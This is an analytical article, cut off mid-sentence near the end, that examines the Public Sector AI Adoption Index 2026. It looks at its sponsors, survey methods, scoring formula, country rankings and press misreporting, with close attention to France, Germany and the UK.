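# The Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026 and whether European governments lag

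## Who made the index and what was reported

The Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026 ranks ten countries by how their public servants experience artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The research firm Public First made the index for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, with sponsorship from Google, and published it on 5 February 2026. The scores come from an online survey of 3,335 people who work for public bodies in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Saudi Arabia came first, with 66 points out of 100, and France last, with 42. On 7 February the broadcaster Euronews reported, in Min's *Which countries are the worst and best in the public sector AI* (2026), that European governments were lagging behind "global peers", and other outlets repeated the claim.

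A country's score is the average of the answers that roughly 300 of its public servants gave about their attitudes, training, tools and workplace rules. Despite the word "adoption" in the title, the score doesn't count the number of AI systems a country runs or the money it spends on them. On the index's web page, Public First (2026) writes that the index goes beyond adoption to "the conditions that enable effective use". In its *Methodology*, Public First calls it the Public Sector AI Experience Index, a name that fits the contents better. In its factsheets on single countries, Public First calls it the Global AI Adoption Index for Public Services. All three names refer to the same survey and scores.

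### The organisations behind it

Public First is a consultancy based in London, with a second office in Washington. According to its *How We Help Clients*, it sells policy advice, economic analysis and opinion research to companies, governments, start-ups and foundations, and it polls regularly for the news organisation Politico. It belongs to the British Polling Council, whose members agree to publish how they conduct their polls. Its chief executive, Rachel Wolf, spoke publicly about the index when it came out.

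The Center for Data Innovation is part of a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a nonprofit, nonpartisan institute that develops and promotes policies to speed up innovation. The Center followed in July 2013. ITIF's *New Policy Research Center Focus Data Innovation* (2013) described its task as developing public policies that "maximize the potential benefits of data" and educating policymakers about them. The Center has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to its *About the Center*. Daniel Castro was the Center's director when the index appeared. He became president of ITIF on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026).

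The Center wants governments and firms to adopt AI quickly, with few rules written specifically for AI. ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page, which collects the Center's work, features a paper on how the EU's digital rules spread abroad. The paper describes their mandatory adoption as "regulatory imperialism" for many countries in the Global South. In September 2026 the Center urged the EU to remove regulatory and procurement barriers so that it could lead in open AI models. These views don't affect the arithmetic of the scores, but the body that commissioned a ranking with two EU countries near the bottom is also a critic of EU digital regulation.

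Google, which sells AI tools and cloud services to governments, has other ties to the Center. It sponsored an event that the Center co-hosted in Washington on 20 January 2026, sixteen days before the index came out. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also appears in ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. So do several of Google's AI competitors, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Public First and the Center had also worked together before the index, holding a joint discussion in May 2025 of new polling on how Americans feel about AI.

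### Terms and indicators

"Public servant" here means anyone who works for national, regional or local government or another public body. The term is broader than "civil servant", which in Britain usually means someone who works for a central government department, though press reports on the index often use the two interchangeably. The survey covered frontline and office staff, managers and senior leaders.

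Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or code on request, as chatbots and writing assistants do.

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval or knowledge, often through a personal account. IGAS, the French state inspectorate for social affairs, describes it in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* as civil servants' "spontaneous and unregulated use of consumer-grade tools". A typical case is a clerk who pastes a citizen's letter into a personal chatbot account to get a draft reply.

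The index has five parts, which Public First calls indicators. Each runs from 0 to 100:

- Enthusiasm is how positive public servants feel about AI and how useful they find it.
- Education covers access to AI training and people's confidence in their own skill.
- Enablement is access to approved AI tools, resources and technical support.
- Empowerment covers clear rules, direction from leaders, and confidence that one's use of AI is permitted.
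- Embedding is how far AI is built into everyday systems and processes, as staff see it.

These categories overlap a little. The press release for the index puts clear guidance from leaders under enablement, while the methodology puts leadership backing under empowerment. The definitions above follow the methodology.

### The ranking and the three groups

A country's overall score is the plain average of its five indicator scores. Public First published these results, and sorted the ten countries into three groups:

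| Rank | Country | Overall score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saudi Arabia | 66 | Advanced adopters |
| 2= | Singapore | 58 | Advanced adopters |
| 2= | India | 58 | Advanced adopters |
| 4 | South Africa | 55 | Uneven adopters |
| 5 | Brazil | 49 | Uneven adopters |
| 6 | United Kingdom | 47 | Uneven adopters |
| 7 | United States | 45 | Uneven adopters |
| 8 | Germany | 44 | Cautious adopters |
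| 9 | Japan | 43 | Cautious adopters |
| 10 | France | 42 | Cautious adopters |

According to Public First, the three advanced adopters took different routes. Saudi Arabia has a top-down national strategy that presents AI as modernisation, and its public servants report clear permission to use it. Singapore's government moves more carefully, with standard tools and explicit authorisation. In India, public servants are more enthusiastic about AI than their systems can support. Among the uneven adopters, AI use is patchy, and poor infrastructure or unclear permission often limits it. In the cautious countries, public servants who use AI tend to use it in specialist projects rather than everyday work.

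These groups follow the order of the scores but not the distances between them. South Africa is grouped with the United States, which it leads by ten points, rather than with Singapore and India, which it trails by three. It also shares a group with Brazil, six points below it, while the lowest uneven adopter and the highest cautious adopter are just one point apart, at 45 and 44. Public First gives no cut-off score in its methodology, so the firm seems to have used its own judgement as well as the scores to group the countries.

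The three European countries in the survey, the UK, Germany and France, average about 44 points, as do the United States and Japan. The UK is in the same group as the United States and scored two points higher. Germany and France are in the same group as Japan, which scored between them. The other five countries, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, India, South Africa and Brazil, average 57. On these figures, "Europe lags" is a fair description relative to those five countries, but not relative to the United States or Japan. The survey also covers only two of the EU's 27 member states.

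### From press release to headline

ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), the publishers' general press release of 5 February, opened by reporting that over 70% of public servants now use AI but only 18% say governments are using it effectively. The release does not use the word "Europe". In it, Wolf commented that some governments "are creating better conditions for real-world use than others", and Castro advised policymakers to learn from the advanced adopters and remove barriers.

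The index's headline numbers are less precise than they look. On the index's page, the 18% are those who think their government uses AI "very effectively", but the opening line of the release omits "very". Someone who thought the government was doing fairly well would presumably fall outside the 18%, so the figure is weak evidence of how many think it is doing badly.

The release also states that 80% of public servants find AI empowering in their daily roles, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. It gives the share as 79% in countries with clear guidance and describes the other countries as far behind, so the average across all countries can't be 80%. In the UK factsheet, Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*, only 39% of British respondents describe AI as empowering. Perhaps the 80% refers to people who already use AI, but ITIF does not say so.

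The European angle came with the Euronews article two days later. Min attributed to the study the finding that European governments lag, and wrote that France, Germany and the UK were struggling to turn their ambitions into practical tools for civil servants. The index includes each country's result, but the general release does not generalize from those three countries to Europe. The article also omits results that would have qualified the claim. Min mentioned that Germany and France belong to a risk-averse group but not that Japan does too, and she noted some progress in the UK but not that the United States had scored lower. A reader would have come away thinking that the main difference was between Europe and everyone else.

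Min's article also got some details wrong. Min wrote that 70% of employees who actively use AI in organisations with limited guidance do so without their employer's knowledge. Public First's figure covers only enthusiastic AI users in workplaces that score low on enablement, the indicator for tools and support. Some of the French figures in the article also do not match the survey.

Other outlets then repeated the story. In Moldova, Logos Press' *Europe lags behind in AI adoption in the public sector* repeated the claim, citing Euronews. In France, The Connexion's *AI usage on the rise in France but lags behind UK and* repeated that the country "ranks last in a new global AI adoption index", and gave the date of publication as 7 February, the date of the Euronews article.

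News coverage of the index elsewhere was positive, partly because the publishers' own press releases were. They issued versions for individual countries, with the same quotations and closing paragraphs but different openings. The Saudi version, which Zawya published as *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026), began with the country's first place and the two-thirds of Saudi respondents who said they use AI tools daily. Further down, it reported that half thought their training had been more about compliance than practical skills. Middle East AI News ran the result under a similar headline, *Saudi Arabia leads world in public sector AI adoption*. The South African version, which iAfrica (2026) published, began with the share of public servants who are optimistic about AI (over 60%) and the country's fourth place "globally". It also reported that more than half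 of the country's public servants had started using AI tools only that year, and that 20% had yet to use them.

The rankings "first globally" and "fourth globally" are out of ten countries. The Saudi and South African releases also misstated the main usage figure. According to the index's page, 74% of public servants use AI, and most of them started in the past year. The releases gave 74% as the share "adopting it in the past year", which is a much faster rise than the survey found.

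Interpretations of the UK's result varied by source. The country ranked sixth of ten with 47 points, one point below the median. Public First's UK factsheet placed it "squarely middle-of-the-pack". *Why the UK public sector is falling behind in AI*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Government Transformation, called the result "a lowly sixth" and said this was not good enough for a country with such ambitions. Euronews cited the UK as one of three examples of Europe's lag.

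The index records what public servants in ten countries, three of them European, said about AI at work in late 2025. A low score could mean that a government uses less AI, that its staff are harder to impress, or that the survey reached different kinds of people in different countries.

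## How survey answers become a country score

Public First surveyed 3,335 people from 15 November to 5 December 2025. All of them came from online opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. According to its methodology, panel companies contacted people on Public First's behalf and ran the questionnaire, translated where necessary. The respondents were not a random sample of the public workforce, which limits how much can be concluded from small differences between countries.

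### Who answered

Just over half of respondents (54%) worked for local or regional government, 36% for national government and 10% for other public bodies. Office staff without managerial duties made up 42%, managers and supervisors 29%, frontline workers 13% and senior leaders 11%. Public First doesn't describe the other 5%. Because so few respondents were frontline workers, the scores mostly describe AI in offices.

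The share of respondents who worked for national government differed a good deal between countries. In India it was 60% (172 of 289), according to the country's factsheet from Public First. In Japan it was 20% (74 of 372), with another 270 respondents from local or regional government. Germany (26%) and Brazil (27%) were closer to Japan, and the UK was in between, at 39%. If national governments tend to get AI tools before local ones, part of India's lead over Japan could come from the mix of respondents. The methodology doesn't mention any adjustment for this.

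The unequal samples also affect the figures for all ten countries together, such as the 74% who use AI. Public First doesn't mention weighting these figures by the size of each country's workforce. If it pooled the answers, Japan's count for more than India's, and the 74% describes the survey's respondents rather than the world's public servants.

Before calculating scores, Public First removed responses from people who finished unusually quickly or slowly, picked the same option all the way down a list, or failed questions that tested their attention. It also removed duplicates and incoherent written answers, including those that appeared to come from a bot. These standard checks catch careless or fake respondents, but the list doesn't include a check that respondents work for a public body. Public First doesn't report how many responses it removed.

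### From an answer to a score

Public First converted each answer into a number, with higher numbers for better conditions for using AI. For example, its Germany factsheet shows that it asked people how far they agree that their workplace provides the resources they need to use AI effectively, with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On a scale from 0 to 1, these options would normally become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, though the methodology doesn't give the exact values.

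Public First reversed the scoring for questions about barriers, because reporting a barrier should lower the score. For example, someone who reports that not knowing where to start limits their use of AI gets a low value for that answer, and someone who doesn't gets a high one.

Public First scored a question about workplace rules differently, to reward balance. The five options run from "far too restrictive" through "strike the right balance" to "far too lenient". A country with strict rules can therefore do well if its staff think the rules are right, and a country with hardly any rules can lose points.

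Where several questions covered the same ground, Public First averaged them or counted the positive answers, for example to capture how many kinds of support a person has. It then took these steps:

1. For each respondent, average the 0–1 values within each of the five indicators.
2. Average the five results, giving each indicator the same weight.
3. Multiply by 100.
4. Average over all the respondents in a country.

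Written as a formula, the score of country $c$ is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} 100 \times \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{1}{K_d}\sum_{k=1}^{K_d} x_{idk}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of respondents in the country, $K_d$ is the number of items in indicator $d$, and $x_{idk}$ is respondent $i$'s value, from 0 to 1, on item $k$ of that indicator.

The five indicators have equal weight, so a question counts for more when its indicator has fewer questions. Each question counts for $1/(5K_d)$ of the overall score, where $K_d$ is the number of questions in its indicator. A question would make up 5% of the overall score if its indicator had four questions, and 2% if it had ten.

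Since every step is a plain average, the order of the steps makes no difference, provided that every respondent has a score on every indicator. That makes it possible to check a country's overall score from its five published indicator scores. For France, taking enthusiasm, education, empowerment, enablement and embedding in turn:

$$\frac{46 + 46 + 39 + 42 + 36}{5} = \frac{209}{5} = 41.8$$

Public First reports this as 42. The same sum for Germany is (49 + 49 + 42 + 41 + 37) / 5 = 43.6, reported as 44, and for the UK it is (47 + 51 + 49 + 47 + 42) / 5 = 47.2, reported as 47. The other seven countries check out too. These are the indicator scores that Public First published, with the unrounded average added:

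| Country | Enthusiasm | Education | Enablement | Empowerment | Embedding | Average | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 79 | 68 | 55 | 69 | 60 | 66.2 | 66 |
| Singapore | 65 | 61 | 50 | 61 | 53 | 58.0 | 58 |
| India | 71 | 63 | 48 | 59 | 50 | 58.2 | 58 |
| South Africa | 63 | 59 | 49 | 54 | 50 | 55.0 | 55 |
| Brazil | 60 | 54 | 41 | 46 | 44 | 49.0 | 49 |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 51 | 47 | 49 | 42 | 47.2 | 47 |
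| United States | 43 | 50 | 45 | 46 | 39 | 44.6 | 45 |
| Germany | 49 | 49 | 41 | 42 | 37 | 43.6 | 44 |
| Japan | 51 | 43 | 44 | 39 | 37 | 42.8 | 43 |
| France | 46 | 46 | 42 | 39 | 36 | 41.8 | 42 |

Rounding doesn't affect the order at the bottom. The published figures imply that France's exact score must be between 41.5 and 42.3 and Japan's between 42.5 and 43.3, so France is lower. The table is more reliable than the text of the factsheets. In the Germany factsheet, Public First describes Germany's education score as the lowest in the index, but the table shows lower scores for Japan and France.

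### Different countries behind similar totals

France ranks last overall, but it is alone in last place on only one indicator, embedding, where it trails Germany and Japan by one point. It ties with Japan for last place on empowerment. The United States has the lowest score on enthusiasm, at 43, three points below France. Germany and Brazil share the lowest score on enablement, and Japan has the lowest on education.

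France ranks below Japan because of its lower enthusiasm score. Japan leads by five points on enthusiasm, two on enablement and one on embedding, while France leads by three on education. Japan's net lead is five indicator points, or one point in the overall score. If the index averaged only the other four indicators, France and Japan would tie for last at 40.75, and the UK would overtake Brazil.

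Brazil and the UK are two points apart overall, but they differ more on individual components. Brazil scored 13 points higher on enthusiasm and six points lower on enablement. Public First's Brazil factsheet reports that 89% of public servants say AI saves time, while 61% think their organisation fails to provide what they need to use it effectively. To improve on its overall score of 49, Brazil would have to do quite different things from a country that scored 49 on every component.

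Because the score is a plain average, a country can make up for missing tools with enthusiastic staff, point for point. This fits poorly with the index's page, where Public First describes the indicators as "mutually reinforcing" and warns that high enthusiasm without enablement stalls adoption. If that is right, a country with both should gain more than the sum of the two, which a plain average can't reflect.

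Equal weights also do not give the indicators equal influence on the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a paper on composite indicators, explains that weights in a linear average determine how much a gain in one component can offset a loss in another, and that people wrongly read them as measures of importance. A component does more to separate countries when their scores on it differ widely. In the index, enthusiasm scores range from 43 to 79, but enablement scores only from 41 to 55. Each indicator has a nominal weight of 20%, but if the variance of the overall scores is divided among the indicators by their covariance with the total, enthusiasm accounts for about 28%, empowerment for 24% and enablement for 10%.

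France, Germany and the UK trail the five top-scoring countries most in how their staff feel about AI (enthusiasm) and least in the tools their staff can get (enablement). The average gap is 20 points on enthusiasm, 14 on empowerment, 13 on embedding, 12 on education and 5 on enablement. The small gap on enablement may partly come from how Public First built that indicator, since all ten countries score close together on it. On average, the three European countries score four points above the United States on enthusiasm and one to three points below it on the other four measures.

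### Conditions for use, and use itself

The score blends attitudes and skills with permissions and tools, so ITIF's description of higher scores as "more mature, supportive conditions for AI adoption" is fair. France's score of 42 doesn't mean that 42% of its public servants use AI, or that 42% of them gave positive answers.

A country can rank above another on conditions for AI use but below it on actual use. Germany scored one point higher than Japan, but more than a third of German respondents had never used AI at work, compared with three in ten in Japan.

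The score partly reflects how much people use AI, because Enthusiasm includes how often they report good experiences with it, and people who have never used AI have none to report. Public First's UK factsheet lists experiences the survey asked about, such as AI saving an hour of work in a few minutes. A country with many non-users would probably score lower on such questions even if those people had nothing against AI.

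This mixture may explain why a country's enthusiasm score doesn't match its answers to the most obvious question, how people feel about AI in the public sector. Public First found that 41% of American and 33% of French respondents were optimistic, but the United States has a lower enthusiasm score than France. Japan, where 40% were optimistic, scored eight points higher than the United States.

Public First treats shadow AI, where staff rely on personal accounts instead of workplace tools, as a sign of poor enablement. A clerk who uses a personal chatbot every day could therefore score lower on that indicator than a colleague who never uses AI. But the effect can't be overwhelming, because India scored four points higher than Japan on enablement even though over 70% of Indian respondents had at least once used AI without their manager knowing and most Japanese respondents had not.

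The scale has no fixed meaning either. Public First's factsheets briefly describe each indicator score, and the same number can get very different descriptions. Public First describes South Africa's 49 on enablement as "broad access to approved AI tools", but Germany's 49 on education as training that is "limited, low quality, or absent". On enablement, India scored 48, one point below South Africa, but Public First reports only "some" available tools and uneven access there. India and South Africa both scored 50 on embedding, yet Public First describes India as having formal processes that support AI use and South Africa as having "early or uneven institutionalisation".

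Public First seems to have based these descriptions on how the ten countries compare on each indicator, which would explain why a score of 49 is called good on one indicator and poor on another. If so, the descriptions show where a country stands among the ten, but not whether its offices are well equipped. The comparisons aren't always consistent either. In the South African factsheet, Public First calls enablement both a relative strength and the country's weakest area.

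### What Public First has not published

The methodology outlines how Public First combined answers into scores, but it doesn't list the questions in each indicator, and the factsheets show only some of the wording. Public First also doesn't explain how it scored "don't know", or what it did when a question didn't apply, such as when people who had never used AI were asked about using it. Those choices could change a country's score by more than the one point that separates countries ranked next to each other at the bottom of the table.

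The index also gives no cut-off for the "high" and "low" groups in many of its headline findings. Public First refers to high-empowerment and low-empowerment workplaces, but it surveyed individuals, so these are presumably groups of respondents sorted by their own scores. If so, some of the differences between the groups result from how the groups were defined. For example, about 77% of people in high-empowerment settings agree that leaders give clear direction on AI, against 3% in low-empowerment ones, but clear direction from leaders is part of how Public First defines empowerment.

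The methodology does not mention weighting, and it describes country scores as averages of "respondent-level results", which suggests that every respondent counted equally. Public First does weight other polls. *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026) describes a Public First survey of 5,583 British adults, weighted by age, gender, region and social grade to match the population, and offers the full tables for download. Weighting a sample of public servants is harder because it requires reliable figures on each country's public workforce.

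The posts that Public First (2026) listed on its website in February include polling for Google in the EU and for several other clients, but no similar tables for the index. The firm states that it followed the rules of the British Polling Council. Under the council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, a member must put the exact questions, full tables and any weighting for a published poll on its website within two working days, or give them to anyone who asks. Public First could therefore follow the rules without posting the tables.

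The published results also leave out the spread of scores within each country. Two countries could both score 50 on enablement and rank equally, one because nearly everyone has a few basic tools, and the other because half the staff have everything they need and half have nothing. The first might need better tools, while the second would need to give more staff the tools it already has.

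## What public servants in France, Germany and the UK said

The three European scores are based on answers from 342 people in France, 315 in Germany and 345 in the UK. In France, nearly half had never used AI at work, and many saw little use for it in their jobs. Most German respondents felt confident with AI tools, but about a third were unsure about their workplace's AI policy. In the UK, most said AI use was growing, though mainly for simple tasks.

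The public servants all answered in November and December 2025, before some large government programmes began. *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French prime minister had pledged €655 million for AI, including one chatbot for about a million state employees.

### France

About 45% of the French respondents, or roughly 154 people, had never used AI at work. Two-thirds (66%) had received no AI training, and 27% said that their organisation had invested in AI tools. These figures come from Kiteworks' account of the index, *France's Public Sector AI Adoption Crisis*. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risks of unapproved AI use, but its numbers match other sources where they overlap. Min gave the same 45% and 27%, and the French indicator scores match the index's own results.

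In France, 45% of respondents had never used AI at work, so about 55% had used it at least once, compared with 74% across all ten countries. Over half of the French respondents also said that AI use had stagnated or declined in the past year. The low figure may reflect low AI use across France as much as anything specific to its government. In a survey by the research centre Crédoc, reported by The Connexion, 48% of people in France aged 12 and over had used an AI tool for any purpose in 2025. The comparison is loose, because Crédoc's respondents included schoolchildren and people in their sixties, but it doesn't suggest that public servants use AI less than the rest of the country.

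The 27% could understate how many French organisations have bought AI tools, because it is the share of respondents who know of an investment. Public First found that many people in workplaces with unclear rules don't know whether their employer has made one. In France, more than two in five respondents were unsure whether their workplace had an AI policy, more than a third were unclear about what they could use AI for, and more than half disagreed that their leaders communicate clearly about AI. If some of these people already have a tool they don't know about, telling them would be much easier than buying a new one.

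Only 33% of French respondents were optimistic about AI in the public sector, the lowest share of the ten countries. The published chart shows only the optimists, so the other 67% may include many people with no strong view. Kiteworks also reports that 58% of French respondents had never discussed using AI with a colleague. Its fuller description adds "or witnessed colleagues expressing excitement about it", so the figure may partly measure excitement about AI among colleagues rather than discussion of it.

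Kiteworks draws from the index an explanation of why France might stay at the bottom:

1. Few organisations build AI into their everyday systems, so few people use it.
2. Because few people use it, few see it save time or improve a service.
3. Without visible benefits, staff stay unenthusiastic.
4. Unenthusiastic staff put little pressure on their organisations to invest in tools and training, which leads back to the first step.

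Min quoted a similar passage from the French results: "without hands-on experience, its value remains abstract for many workers." The French answers fit each step of this explanation. But Public First surveyed people only once, so the answers can't show whether the lack of experience or the low opinion of AI came first. Some respondents may have jobs in which a chatbot can't do much. They would also have little experience of AI, see few benefits and feel no need for training, and their employers would be right not to spend much on it. One way to test the two explanations would be to give AI tools to some French offices and see whether opinions improved as people used them.

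Germany's results fit poorly with a cycle in which little use leads to little interest. Over a third of German respondents had never used AI at work and 30% reported investment in AI tools, figures close to France's. But optimism in Germany was 46%, 13 points higher than in France and three points higher than in the UK.

Public First also describes much the same cycle in Japan, though Kiteworks presents it as peculiar to France. Public First says that limited exposure in Japan means few workers see tangible benefits, which contributes to low optimism. In Japan, 30% had never used AI at work and 40% were optimistic. The cycle may help explain the French results, but not why France came out lower than the other two cautious countries.

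### The 74% error

Kiteworks reports that 31% of French public servants believed AI could do none of their work, and that another 44% thought only a small part of their work could benefit. Min puts the share who said AI could do none of their work at 74%, which appears to be wrong.

The two shares add up to 75%, but rounding could easily explain the one-point difference from 74%. For example, 30.7% and 43.6% round to 31% and 44%, while their sum, 74.3%, rounds to 74%. Most likely, someone added the two answers and then described the total using only the more negative one. The 74% could instead be a copying mistake, because Min's article also gives that figure as the share of public servants who use AI across the ten countries.

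Min's version also fits poorly with the other French results. About 55% of respondents had used AI at work. If 74% thought AI could do no part of their job, then at least 29% of all respondents (74 + 55 − 100), or more than half of the users, must have thought so despite having used it at work. That is possible, since people can try a tool and find it useless, but it would be strange for so many users. The 31% figure avoids this problem, because everyone who saw no use for AI could be among the 45% who had not used it at work.

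The mistake makes French public servants look much more hostile to AI than they are. A caseworker who thinks AI could help only with drafting letters would be counted in the 44%, and might be right about the job. Almost one in three saw no use at all, which is still a large share but far below the 74% that Logos Press and The Connexion both repeated.

### Germany

Of the 315 German respondents, 189 worked for local or regional government, 83 for national government and 43 for other public bodies. Responsibility for AI is split across these levels, so respondents were describing many employers with different rules and tools. More than half of respondents had received no AI training, and 44% said their organisation didn't provide the resources they needed to use AI effectively.

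Public First sees a gap between what German public servants can do and what their workplaces support. It reports that 62% felt confident using AI tools, while more than a third had never used AI at work. These figures don't establish a gap by themselves, because the fewer than two-thirds who had used AI at work could be almost the same people as the 62% who felt confident. Most respondents had also used AI in their personal lives, so some are probably confident with it but don't use it at work. Public First doesn't report how many.

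There is clearer evidence that German staff don't know what is allowed. A majority said leaders fail to give clear direction on AI, and more than one in three felt their workplace made it difficult to use AI where it would help. Public First describes the same 32% both as people unsure what policies or guidance their workplace has and as people unsure whether it has a formal policy at all. Under the first description, these staff might only need to read existing guidance, but the second leaves open the possibility that their workplace has no formal policy.

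Public First concludes that public servants in Germany who don't know whether the rules permit AI mostly do without it, rather than asking or using it quietly. Most respondents said they had never used AI at work without their manager's knowledge or through a personal account. When asked what would encourage them to use AI more, they most often chose reassurance that data would stay private and secure (38%) and clearer advice on using AI in public-sector work (37%).

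Public First's explanation is a culture of compliance, in which people wait for explicit approval. This is plausible because German offices have to comply with the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Germany's own data protection law. Unclear rules deter clerks much as a ban would, since a clerk who pastes a citizen's file into a personal chatbot account might break the law and would probably get no credit for the few minutes saved.

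But the figures on hidden use are weaker evidence than they seem, because the "most" who never used AI secretly at work include everyone who has never used it there at all, whatever their attitude to rules. Testing whether unclear rules lead people to hide their AI use requires knowing what share of AI users have hidden it.

Public First published enough detail to estimate this for Japan, which it also describes as strongly compliance-oriented. It writes that "the great majority" of Japanese respondents had never used AI without their manager's knowledge or through a personal login. Its chart shows 55% and 56% for these two answers, while 40% to 43% had done each of these things at least once. Since 30% had never used AI at work, the users were at most 70% of the sample. Hidden use was therefore common among them:

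$$\frac{40}{70} \approx 57\% \qquad \frac{43}{70} \approx 61\%$$

More than half of the Japanese respondents who used AI had probably hidden it at some point. Public First gives no exact share for Germany, saying only that "most" had never hidden their use. If the German answers were similar to the Japanese ones, unclear rules would be stopping some people from using AI while others used it secretly. The German survey is stronger evidence that unclear rules stop some people from using AI than it is evidence against secret use.

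Kiteworks argues that motivated French staff work around their institutions, citing the nearly one in three who said their workplace makes it difficult to use AI where it would help. But that complaint was slightly more common in Germany, where Public First draws the opposite conclusion. Staff who face this difficulty might give up or use a personal account, and the complaint alone isn't enough to tell which. Kiteworks gives no figure for hidden AI use in France.

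Fear of losing their jobs doesn't seem to hold German public servants back. In the survey, 57% thought AI was unlikely to lead to staff cuts, and most expected it to have only a limited effect on their own job. This may also explain why Germany's enthusiasm score wasn't high even though optimism was higher there than in France or the UK, since people who expect little to change have little reason to be excited.

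Some of Public First's text on Germany contradicts its own numbers. It calls Germany's education score the lowest in the index, but France and Japan scored lower. It also says that most German workers are "mildly optimistic", although its chart shows 46%.

The short descriptions beside the German indicator scores are also unreliable. One says that poor training leads to "low confidence", but 62% of German respondents felt confident. Public First uses almost the same sentence for Japan, where it fits because about 80% of respondents did not feel confident. Public First seems to have reused standard descriptions without always checking them against the survey answers. The survey percentages are a better guide where they conflict with the descriptions.

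### The United Kingdom

The British sample was more evenly split than the German one, with 149 people from local or regional government, 136 from national government and 60 from other public bodies. In the survey, 60% said that AI use had increased over the past year, but this figure doesn't measure how large the increase was.

Public First reports that people mostly used AI for basic work such as drafting and analysis, which suggests that much of the growth was in this kind of use. Only 26% used it to improve workflows, and 17% used it for advanced or technical tasks.

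British respondents were more convinced of AI's potential than of its results so far. Two-thirds (66%) believed it could save time, but only 38% thought their team was using it effectively, and 37% said the same of their organisation. Public First also asked about five good experiences, such as AI doing something unexpected but helpful. For each of the five, most respondents said they hadn't had it. The problem was different in France, where almost a third thought AI could do none of their work.

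Training had reached 37% of British respondents, while 54% had received none. Of those with training, 75% found AI easy to use, compared with 60% of the whole sample. From these figures one can work out the share among everyone else:

$$\frac{60 - 0.37 \times 75}{0.63} \approx 51\%$$

People with training were about 24 percentage points more likely to find AI easy to use. Some of that difference may be because people who already like AI are probably more likely to sign up for a course. 44% of respondents said that training felt like an afterthought in their organisation.

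Most British public servants therefore learn about AI in other ways, most often from colleagues, followed by online guides, forums and YouTube. Colleagues know the job, but learning from them works badly in a team where nobody knows much about AI. In the survey, 63% said they knew "a little" or "nothing at all" about AI, and more than two in five lacked confidence in their ability to use it effectively.

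In the survey, 46% said that leaders gave no clear direction on how to use AI, and around two in five were unsure what they could use it for or whether their current use complied with policy. The UK government has central guidance, the AI Playbook, so part of the problem may be that staff haven't seen it or don't know how it applies to them. Public First recommends that leaders of government departments reinforce the Playbook. That could help central government staff, but most of the 149 respondents in local and regional government don't answer to a department.

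In the UK, 60% of public servants reported growth in AI use, in a workforce about as unsure of the rules as the French one. Public First writes that unclear rules stall uptake, and they may well have slowed it, but they evidently haven't stopped it. One possible reason is that drafting and summarising seem harmless enough to try without asking, whereas connecting AI to a case-management system would need somebody's approval. That would fit the pattern of widespread simple use and little advanced use, though the published results don't include a direct test of it.

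Public First is inconsistent about the UK too. It says that the country "scores highly" on education, but ranks it sixth of ten on that indicator and lists education among the country's lower scores. The more important inconsistency concerns enablement, which Public First defines as access to tools and support. It writes that the UK's challenge "is not infrastructure or access, but weak enablement", yet elsewhere lists uneven access to tools as a factor holding the UK back.

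The UK's enablement score of 47 is inconclusive. It ranks fifth of the ten countries, and none of the UK's other scores ranks higher. On the index's web page, Public First calls the American score of 45 for enablement "strong". The share of British respondents who have an approved AI tool at work would be more useful. Public First gives a similar figure for the United States, where 89% of those who use AI at work have access to tools through their organisation, but its UK factsheet has no equivalent.

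### What the three share and where they differ

The table shows the most comparable answers side by side. The French figures come from Kiteworks's reporting, except those on optimism, which Public First published for all ten countries.

| | France | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 342 | 315 | 345 |
| Have never used AI at work | 45% | Over a third | No figure in factsheet |
| Have had no AI training | 66% | Over half | 54% |
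| Say their organisation has invested in AI tools | 27% | 30% | No figure in factsheet |
| Say leaders give no clear direction on AI | Over half | Over half | 46% |
| Unsure about AI policy or permitted uses | Over two in five | 32% | Around two in five |
| Optimistic about AI in the public sector | 33% | 46% | 43% |

In all three countries, more than half of respondents had received no training, and about half or more said that their leaders gave no clear direction. Fewer than half were optimistic about AI. Optimism was similar in the United States (41%) and Japan (40%), but ranged from 63% to 95% in the other five countries. South Africa, the lowest of those five, was 17 points above Germany, and no country fell between them.

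France stands out from Germany and the UK on training and optimism. The share of public servants without training was 12 points higher in France than in the UK, and the share who were optimistic was ten points lower. The policy figures are harder to compare because the French and German ones measure whether people know of a policy, while the British one measures whether they know what it allows.

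Germany and the UK are more alike than Public First's accounts of them suggest. Public First presents confidence as a German strength, at 62%, and describes British confidence as limited. But if just over two in five British respondents lacked confidence, almost 60% had it, only a few points below the German figure. The contrast depends partly on which answers Public First chose to highlight. It reports how many people have never used AI at work for Germany, and how many have noticed growth for the UK. If it gave both figures for both countries, its accounts of gradual progress in the UK and hesitation in Germany might look much closer.

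The recommendations for Germany and the UK are also nearly identical: make clear what staff may do, train them for their actual tasks, and help successful experiments spread. The advice that Kiteworks reports for France also starts with clear permission, along with secure tools, but puts more emphasis on showing people how AI could help with their own jobs and encouraging colleagues to discuss it. If almost a third of French public servants think AI can do nothing for them, permission alone is unlikely to change how they work.

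## How much weight the ranking can bear

France ranks last, one point below Japan. The scores are based on the answers of 342 people in France and 372 in Japan, and another few hundred people in either country would have answered somewhat differently. The scores are also subject to error because people who join online panels differ from those who don't, and people in different countries have different habits when they fill in questionnaires. Even a gap too large for these errors to explain would only show a difference between particular countries, not between Europe and the rest of the world.

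### Chance differences between samples

For a random sample, statisticians usually report a 95% margin of error, a range wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. For the 45% of French respondents who had never used AI at work, it is

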